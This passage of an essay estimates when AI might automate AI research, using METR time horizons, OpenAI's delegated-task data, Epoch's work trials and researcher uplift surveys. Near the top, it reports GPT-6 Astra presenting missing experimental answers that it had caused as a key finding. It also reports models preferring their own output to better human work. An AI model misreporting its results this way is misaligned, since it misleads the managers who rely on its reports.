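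Epoch counts that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. For example, when asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran to completion would have missed this mistake, which would have misled a research manager who trusted the report.

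Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have models supervise each other's research.

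The two leaders are 17 points apart at real work but score about the same on ECI, so the index is missing something the work requires. That is a problem for anyone who forecasts from it. Scores by subject partly explain the mismatch. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164, but on software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

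A trend is harder to read in Epoch's scores. OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65% from October to November while Anthropic's gained 17 points, and two readings a few weeks apart are too few to show which is typical. Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. These removals hold the average down, so the score could stay flat for years while Epoch handed over more of its work to models.

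### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The largest body of evidence from real research comes from OpenAI, which tracks the tasks its researchers hand to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two days before METR's update, reports that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports the 46% figure.

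If success falls with task length along the same gentle S-curve, a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours gives a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR's 27-hour horizon is about eleven times longer. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

The rate of improvement looks much closer to METR's. Going from 23% to 46% raises the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85, which on that curve is one and a half doublings of the horizon in seven or eight months, or one about every five months. If success declines more gradually with task length, as the wider gaps between METR's 50% and 80% horizons would imply, the same change is two doublings, or one about every four months. Both estimates are rough, but neither is far from METR's 3.6 months. On these figures, performance on real tasks is far behind performance on the benchmark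 but is improving only somewhat more slowly.

Success rates vary widely around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model for its users. A project that spends half its time on each could at most double its speed if agents took over only the first. The gap also suggests that whether a computer can check the answer doesn't explain everything, since a computer can often check inference code. Inference coding also requires fitting a change into a large system whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

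### Why delegation is a moving target

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. An agent might succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of novel ones. If 80% of its delegated tasks are routine, its overall success rate is 60%. Once researchers trust it enough to make half the delegated tasks novel, the rate falls to 45%, even though the agent is no worse. The rate can also rise without the agent improving, when researchers learn what it does badly and stop delegating those tasks.

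OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), gives some reason to think the first effect is stronger. It reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Task length controls only loosely for difficulty, so the two-to-four-hour tasks in the autumn may have been harder than those in March. If they were, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

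In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours, because a system can complete some tasks of several days without completing most of them, and because much of what researchers do is not well-defined.

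An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher spends 30 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and redoes every failed task from scratch. Doubling the success rate from March's 23% to the current 46% then raises the average saving on a three-hour task almost fivefold, from 11 minutes to 53. If instructing and checking take an hour, as they might for work that depends on judgement, the researcher would have lost an average of 19 minutes per task in March and would save 23 minutes now. Controlled trials also find that better agents save time even before they can work alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with a newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with an older one.

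This is why data on delegated tasks can be evidence of faster research without being evidence of full automation. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, so OpenAI evidently values the help. But an Automated Coder, as the AI Futures Project defines it, can't depend on people to catch and fix its failures.

### Naam's ratios of 33 and 41

Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to compare time horizons on real work with the benchmark trend, both at 80% success. For the benchmark trend, Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR time horizons. The converted horizon was 33 times the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the one seen inside Google. The timeline in the original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

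A second comparison used the best model from any company. Naam estimated that the frontier 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The models in the first comparison therefore had converted horizons of a little over six hours.

METR's November measurements provide a check on these ratios. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours. That range fits the six hours behind the ratios of 33 and 41, but not the 26.7 hours behind the ratios of 133 and 177. The larger ratios therefore probably reflect an overstretched extrapolation more than poor performance on real work.

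One of the three objections Naam lists to the argument is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Using it does add error, because converting a general index into a software horizon can overrate a model whose strength is mathematics, as GPT-6 Astra's is. But five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, and the 33-fold gap is about five doublings. To account for the whole gap, ECI would have to overrate OpenAI's models by about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent pace, whereas Astra's overall score is only two points above its software score.

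Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that those two companies' internal data understate the frontier. Epoch's trial, in which Fable 5.2 led at real work, gives this some support. Nobody outside Anthropic can test it properly, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. But the objection applies only to the comparison with the best model from any company. A rival's lead can't change the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with those same models' benchmark scores.

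The remaining objection, that some tasks are impossible, does much more damage. People sometimes delegate tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because the instructions are contradictory, the data don't exist or the agent has no access to the right system. Benchmark designers try to weed such tasks out. Even a small share of them hardly affects the 50% horizon but shortens the 80% horizon drastically. The table shows this for an agent with a horizon of eight hours on the tasks that are possible, again with β = 1:

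| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None |

If 20% of tasks are impossible for the agent, it can't reach 80% success at any task length. If 15% are impossible, its 50% horizon is about eleven times its 80% horizon, compared with four times if none are. OpenAI's figures have a similar ratio, with a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, so a 15% share of impossible tasks would roughly reproduce both. Other curves would also fit these two numbers, so they can't confirm the explanation, but they do show that an agent can have a very short 80% horizon without being weak.

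Part of the ratio may also come from whose time is used to measure the tasks. METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as outsiders on METR's own code. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would take, and METR by how long a contractor with no background would take, the same task counts as much shorter at OpenAI. Even if OpenAI's researchers were only three times as fast as contractors, adjusting for this would reduce a ratio of 33 to 11. If impossible tasks account for another factor of four, as they do in the table's 15% row, the remaining ratio is less than three.

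The short internal horizons still matter. A company that wants agents to run its research unsupervised also has to deal with contradictory instructions and missing data, and a good human researcher notices when a task is impossible and says so. Naam's ratio is a better guide to how much people must still do to prepare work for models than to how far the models' abilities fall short of their benchmark scores, which it measures poorly.

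### A constant gap and a widening one

How much the gap between benchmarks and real work should change a forecast depends on whether it is growing. A constant gap has the same effect as the systematic errors in human task times that ErnestScribbler studied: AI reaches each level of ability later, but the doubling time stays the same. If the gap is widening, AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, so the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one to extrapolate.

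The difference is large over a few years. Take an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours on benchmarks and 12 minutes on real tasks, and ask when each would reach 167 hours, a month of work:

| What the forecaster assumes | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon applies to real work | 3.6 months | 17 months |
| Real work lags by a constant factor of 33 | 3.6 months | 35 months |
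| Real work also improves half as fast | 7.2 months | 70 months |

The constant gap adds 18 months whether the target is a month of work or a year. If the gap widens, the delay grows with the distance to the target, and after three years the ratio would have risen from 33 to more than 1,000.

Naam argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Nguyen and Fithian identified a flat stretch in METR's tasks, where a model with a 12-minute horizon should need only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes. The slow growth is more striking because it happened on this stretch. If OpenAI's agents did not make that step easily, something other than task length was probably holding them back.

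Impossible tasks could instead explain why the 80% horizon stopped growing, but only if their share was rising. In the table of horizons, raising that share from 10% to 15% halves the 80% horizon, which cancels a full doubling in the agent's ability. The share could easily rise that much if researchers began giving agents more ambitious and less carefully prepared work. Their agents would then appear to make no progress at 80% while improving quickly at 50%, which is roughly the pattern in OpenAI's data.

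The lull in delegated work from June to October also lasted only four months. If a four-month burst on a benchmark is too short to establish a new trend, so is this lull. The rise from 23% to 46% covers a longer period and suggests a doubling time of four or five months. If that holds, real work is falling behind the benchmark slowly. Even if real work takes five months to double and the benchmark takes 3.6, the ratio between them takes more than a year to double.

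The evidence that there is a large gap between benchmark performance and real research work is therefore much better than the evidence that the gap is growing fast. The evidence for a large gap comes from METR's judgement tasks, the maintainers, Epoch's staff and OpenAI's researchers, who used different tasks and standards. A forecaster who takes dates directly from the benchmark chart should add roughly one to two years for work that resembles OpenAI's delegated tasks, and a wider margin for choosing research directions, because nobody has a trend to extrapolate there. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of delegated tasks, with the original instructions, and running each new model on it.

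## Turning a growth rate into a date

A forecaster who has a time horizon and a doubling time needs one more number to get a date: the horizon at which AI could do the job in question. The rest is a short formula:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long, so reaching a horizon of that length would take about 6.2 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 74). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until September 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

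If the job requires a horizon of three working years, the horizon must double 7.8 more times, which takes 28 months at the fast pace and 55 at the older one. Requiring one year instead of three removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by almost six months at the fast pace and by eleven at the older one.

Errors in the horizons matter less than errors in the pace, because the formula takes the logarithm of the horizons but multiplies by the doubling time. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 either way, shifts the date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast pace. Using seven months per doubling instead of 3.6 makes the date 21 months later. The pace could also slow, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted. If the fast pace lasts one more year and seven-month doublings then return, models reach the one-year horizon after 32 months, in July 2029.

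### Asking for more than even odds

The 27-hour figure is a 50% horizon, and few companies would give a year of work to a system that fails half the time. Requiring a higher success rate delays the date. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Todd gives horizons of about 14 hours at 50%, a little above METR's estimate of 12, and one hour at 80%. A working year is 7.2 doublings from 14 hours and 11 doublings from one hour. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in April 2028 and the 80% horizon in mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, the gap between those dates would be more than two years.

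A model's 50% horizon is usually four to six times its 80% horizon. If that holds for the 27-hour model, using the 80% standard adds seven to nine months to the 22 months, which also gives mid-2029. Starting from real work instead of a benchmark delays the date further. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 12 minutes for OpenAI's delegated tasks. Reaching a working year from there takes 13.3 doublings, or four years at the fast pace.

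A project that runs for a year without supervision may need a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. On the gentle S-curve used in earlier sections (β = 1), the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take another 6.6 doublings, which would more than double the 22 months. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, so a stricter standard should delay the date without changing the growth rate.

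### Which horizon would be enough

The table starts from 27 hours at 50% success:

| Required horizon | Doublings | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| One working year | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Three working years | 7.8 | 28 | 55 |
| 100 working years | 12.9 | 46 | 90 |

Nobody knows which row's horizon is long enough. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years. AI would reach those two horizons about three years apart at the fast pace and six years apart at the slow one.

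A threshold makes most sense if long tasks are the only thing AI still can't do. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that when the team began writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's intuition was roughly that AI was already very good at everything else and mainly needed training on tasks with many steps. But Kokotajlo has since named two other limitations as plausible, learning continuously on the job and learning from little data. METR's tasks hardly test the first, because they are self-contained and METR compares the models with new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project, rather than with a researcher who is a few months into a year-long project.

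The meaning of a year-long task is also unclear. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. If a manager can divide a year of AI research into month-long pieces, a one-month horizon might be enough for most of it. Deciding which pieces are worth doing is harder to divide, and it is hard to tell from METR's software tasks how long a horizon that requires. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. At the fast pace, each order of magnitude shifts the date by a year.

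The people who use the threshold most have become less sure of it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They have since added methods based on uplift and revenue.

Testing models directly has so far given only a probable lower bound on the required horizon. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it probably could not fully automate AI research, so the required horizon is probably longer than that model's. Testing could establish an upper bound only once a model could automate the research, and the forecast would no longer be needed then.

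### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model starts from the same calculation, extending METR's trend until it reaches an assumed horizon for an Automated Coder. It then allows for the possibility that companies may not be able to keep increasing their compute and staff at the same rate, that AI may speed up the research, and that each doubling may be easier or harder than the last.

The model measures progress against effective compute instead of time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that trains with twice the compute, using methods that are three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, puts the growth of compute at 2.6-fold a year and that of software efficiency at fivefold,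 so effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

We can use these rates to estimate how much effective compute a given horizon requires. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, so each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute. Extending the horizon from 27 hours to a working year would then take about 120 times as much effective compute as today. The date depends on how quickly companies can supply that compute, which the model simulates year by year.

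Automating coding is only the first stage. The second is automating research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. How long it takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding helps when experiments still need scarce compute.

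In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Its improving research taste could make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, even with no additional compute. This happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Extra compute can keep progress going in either case, so a run in which the doublings don't get shorter may still reach superintelligence, but later.

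The model runs many simulations with different settings and reports a distribution of dates. Kwa counts 33 parameters, and the authors say that only some are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Uncertainty about the required horizon remains and appears as a wider spread of dates.

Forecasting research taste directly would avoid the need for a horizon threshold, because the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher sets the endpoint at the level of the best human. The difficulty is then estimating AI's current level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extended the recent growth of research taste in a straight line and got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's findings at Anthropic, the full model gave February 2027. This date is earlier partly because those simulations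 usually started from a higher level of taste, typically that of a median human researcher, and partly because the full model includes further speed-up from automation.

### Whether each doubling should be easier than the last

An exponential trend gives every doubling the same length. Under faster-than-exponential growth, often called superexponential, each doubling is shorter than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 3.6 months, 3.2 months, 2.9 months and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. The next table compares this with the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer:

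| Required horizon | Months, if doublings shorten by 10% | Months, if they stay the same | Months, if they lengthen by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Three working years | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 working years | 27 | 46 | 87 |
| Infinite | 36 | Never | Never |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, a 100-year horizon arrives only ten months after a one-year horizon, compared with almost five years if each doubling takes longer. Someone who believes in superexponential growth can therefore be confident of an early date without knowing which horizon is enough.

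The AI Futures Model is very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. According to METR's note, changing the one parameter that controls that shape could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, switching to an exponential delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. With an exponential that doubled about every four months, the recent pace, the prediction was 2030. Kokotajlo wasn't sure it made sense to keep the other settings fixed, because a different curve changes what a given horizon means.

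The AI Futures Project's main argument is theoretical. AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which an exponential never does. The project admits that this is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizons. The argument also provides little evidence about timing, because an exponential could reach a 100-year horizon, longer than any project a person could complete, before the curve turned upward.

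A more practical argument, as Todd explains it, is that a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks that take several weeks should also be able to do ones that take several months. A simple model shows how this could work. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Halving that chance doubles the horizon, and if the agent caught every mistake in time, its horizon would have no limit.

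A reader who commented on Todd's essay had come to doubt this over the previous six months. A junior developer who learns to deliver a major feature in a few weeks with little supervision doesn't automatically become about as good as a senior developer at planning and guiding a million-line project over months or years, even though the same reasoning implies they should. Senior work takes other skills, such as designing a system that other people can still change years later.

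Superexponential growth requires only that each doubling of task length take somewhat less new skill than the last, so it is possible even if planning skill alone is not enough, as the reply shows. A person who has run a two-year project may have little left to learn before running a four-year one. But senior engineers learned much of what they know by seeing the results of their own decisions over time. AI might need the same experience, which would make each doubling harder, because a year-long practice task takes far more work to produce and grade than a day-long one.

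METR's data give little support to superexponential growth so far. When METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. If planning skill made long tasks little harder than medium ones, as the planning argument implies, the curve in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of task difficulty should flatten for the longest tasks, but it is flat between two and 30 minutes instead. Neither analysis covers the tasks lasting weeks or months that the argument is about.

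The faster pace since 2024 could be the start of an upward bend. Kokotajlo thought this plausible but not likely, partly because companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning and progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. Kokotajlo also worried that the cost of long tasks would force METR to stop measuring horizons by 2027. We might then be unable to tell whether horizons were shooting upward or still growing steadily.

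METR's simpler model doesn't use time horizons, so the dispute doesn't affect it. It has eight parameters and tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. That share rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100%. People do the rest, so automating half the work doubles output and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Even without superexponential growth, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

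However, the threshold problem also applies to automation. Kwa's range for how readily extra capability turns into automation implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take from under three years to seven and a half years, excluding any speed-up from the automation itself. Kwa names this conversion and how to measure software progress as the two main uncertainties behind timelines.

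### What could slow the doublings

Compute is the most obvious limit, since companies could run short of chips, electricity or investors' money. METR's simpler model has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold in 2030, with the rate falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. If software efficiency kept growing fivefold a year, a drop to twofold compute growth would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to only 4.0. A drop to 1.25-fold would lengthen it to 5.0. A slowdown after 2029 would also come too late to affect a forecast of September 2028, though it would matter more to someone who expects seven-month doublings or a much higher threshold.

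The effect would be larger if a shortage of compute for experiments also slowed software progress. Kwa also expects annual growth in research staff to fall from 100% to 10% after 2029. The AI Futures Project expects the same compute shortage to make further coding improvements matter less and less once AI writes all the code.

Data could also be a limit. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to software, which may be too optimistic if companies can't rely fully on synthetic data, the training material that AI systems produce. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. That year-and-a-half adjustment is about as large as the difference between using 3.6-month and seven-month doublings in the one-year calculation.

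Kwa argues that ordinary slowdowns would not be enough to delay superhuman AI researchers beyond 2036. In the simpler model, a delay that long would require both that capability turn into automation slowly and that returns to research diminish steeply. Otherwise, progress would have to stall, with growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, no breakthroughs in model design, and companies finding nothing new worth spending on. Kwa doubts such a stall because companies have already found several things to scale up one after another, from pretraining to reinforcement learning to the compute a model uses when it answers.

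The last thing that could delay a milestone is a decision to slow down, which no benchmark trend can predict. In their August forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In their November forecasts, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urge one. People who quote these dates often leave out the assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027. The forecaster's overall probability is then 45%, so the milestone goes from likely to slightly unlikely with no change in the benchmark data.

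## Evidence that does not come from benchmarks

The AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Uplift concerns real work, so it bears directly on whether benchmark gains carry over to that work. It also bears on whether a faster pace will last, because AI that speeds up AI researchers can keep progress fast after other causes of the faster pace have ended. Uplift is hard to measure but easy to interpret, since an uplift of 2 means that people get twice as much done.

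### Timing developers with and without AI

In principle, a controlled trial is the best way to measure uplift. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is not evidence of how today's tools affect speed, because they are far better. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters, because most later estimates of uplift rely on self-reports.

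In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten developers from the first and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about how much the speedup from AI had grown.

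The trial had become hard to run because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour unaided, and AI halves the time on four of them but saves only 5% on the other six. The true saving is 23%, but if the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will measure only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Those who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

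METR thinks its estimate of how much AI speeds up developers would have been higher if developers hadn't withheld some tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this among the tasks that developers did submit. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. That supports METR's view, though the effect could be larger than 12%, because the tasks that AI would speed up most were the most likely to be missing.

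Trials are also slow. The second one took six months from start to results, long enough for time horizons to triple at the recent pace. METR could avoid the refusals by comparing a new model with an older one instead of with no AI, as it did in the fixed-task trial where the newer model made people 1.8 times as fast. That design measures how quickly uplift is growing, which forecasters need to know even more than its current level. However, one fixed task may not resemble the rest of research.

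### Asking researchers how much faster they are

A company can survey its staff within days of giving them a new model. According to Todd, the median Anthropic researcher said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean of the researchers' answers was 4x.

Todd and Greenblatt both doubted Anthropic's figure of 4, and Greenblatt put the true uplift at about 1.6. In METR's first trial, developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. The same error would reduce Anthropic's 4 to about 2.8. Nobody knows whether people who use AI all day make the same error, and they would have to overestimate by a factor of 2.5 for the true figure to be 1.6.

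Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level colleague. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could with three months of work on the software around the model. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. With so few respondents, the 95% interval for four out of 18 (22%) runs from about 6% to 48%. Anthropic also suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents.

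Weak surveys can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support the claim that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

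### Counting code instead of asking

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Nobody's opinion of their own speed affects that count. But researchers also read, think, plan and argue, so eight times the code is not eight times the research. In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out how much research it does represent, using a standard economic model of work that needs two inputs:

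researcher uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa asked people what value of β seemed reasonable and uses one half, roughly the median answer, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The uplift depends heavily on β, and would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

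The estimated uplift depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would shift time away from coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. They would spend the freed time on the rest of their research, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code can replace most other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding and would need only about four times the speed to produce eight times as much code, for an uplift of 3.07. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with the most important code, which gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

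All of these figures assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Because code is easier to produce with AI, people also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their own experiments. If AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job and half of its code is nearly useless, the eightfold increase falls to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6, which is Greenblatt's figure. Some of the code also goes into Anthropic's products, which may bring in customers without advancing research.

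Kwa responds to the worry about wordiness by arguing that AI's style can't have changed enough in one quarter to explain the rise in output per person, from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 but notes that others at METR disagree. METR (2026) warned in the same month that code production is hard to translate into research productivity.

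OpenAI tracks how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. These figures respond to changes almost immediately, but they measure how much time and computing the agents use, so a day of failed work counts as much as a day of successful work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in, and planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

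### From faster researchers to faster progress

Todd estimates that multiplying researchers' productivity by 1.6 would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because, as Cotra pointed out, experiments need chips as well as researchers, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs.

Figures from earlier sections roughly reproduce Todd's result. In Greenblatt's equation, better software arrives in proportion to labour^0.55 if compute for experiments is fixed, and 1.6^0.55 is 1.3. The growth rates in METR's simpler timelines model imply that software supplies about 63% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The overall pace is therefore:

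pace = 0.37 + 0.63 × (labour uplift)^0.55

| Labour uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Todd used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI help did not cause the jump at Mythos Preview. The researchers who built it had at best Opus 4.6 to help them, which they thought doubled their productivity. Doubled productivity gives a pace of about 1.3, well below 1.86, the lower of Anthropic's two slope ratios.

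By October the arithmetic was less clear-cut. METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of a doubling in pace implies a labour uplift of about 4.5. Kwa's figure of 2.5 was for the spring. If the gain over unaided work doubled in the next five months, from 1.5 to 3, uplift would have reached 4 by the autumn, which is close enough to 4.5 for METR's attribution to be plausible. Starting from Greenblatt's 1.6, the same growth would have brought uplift to only 2.2, which is too low for the attribution to be plausible.

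The table assumes that companies don't buy more compute for experiments than they otherwise would. It also leaves out methods that work only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a large one. Extra researchers experimenting on small models would hardly notice it. Davidson still thinks the effect on a self-sustaining explosion is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress.

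### Extrapolating uplift minus one

Lifland and colleagues turn uplift into a date by assuming that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the remainder is the part that AI adds. Their formula resembles the one for time horizons:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, which has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

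The method's main advantage is that the finish line matters less. The project's full model puts the required uplift at 32, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months, whereas plausible time-horizon thresholds differ by years. The present uplift matters more:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at five months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.6 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
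| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is the weakest input, because it comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean (uplift − 1) doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

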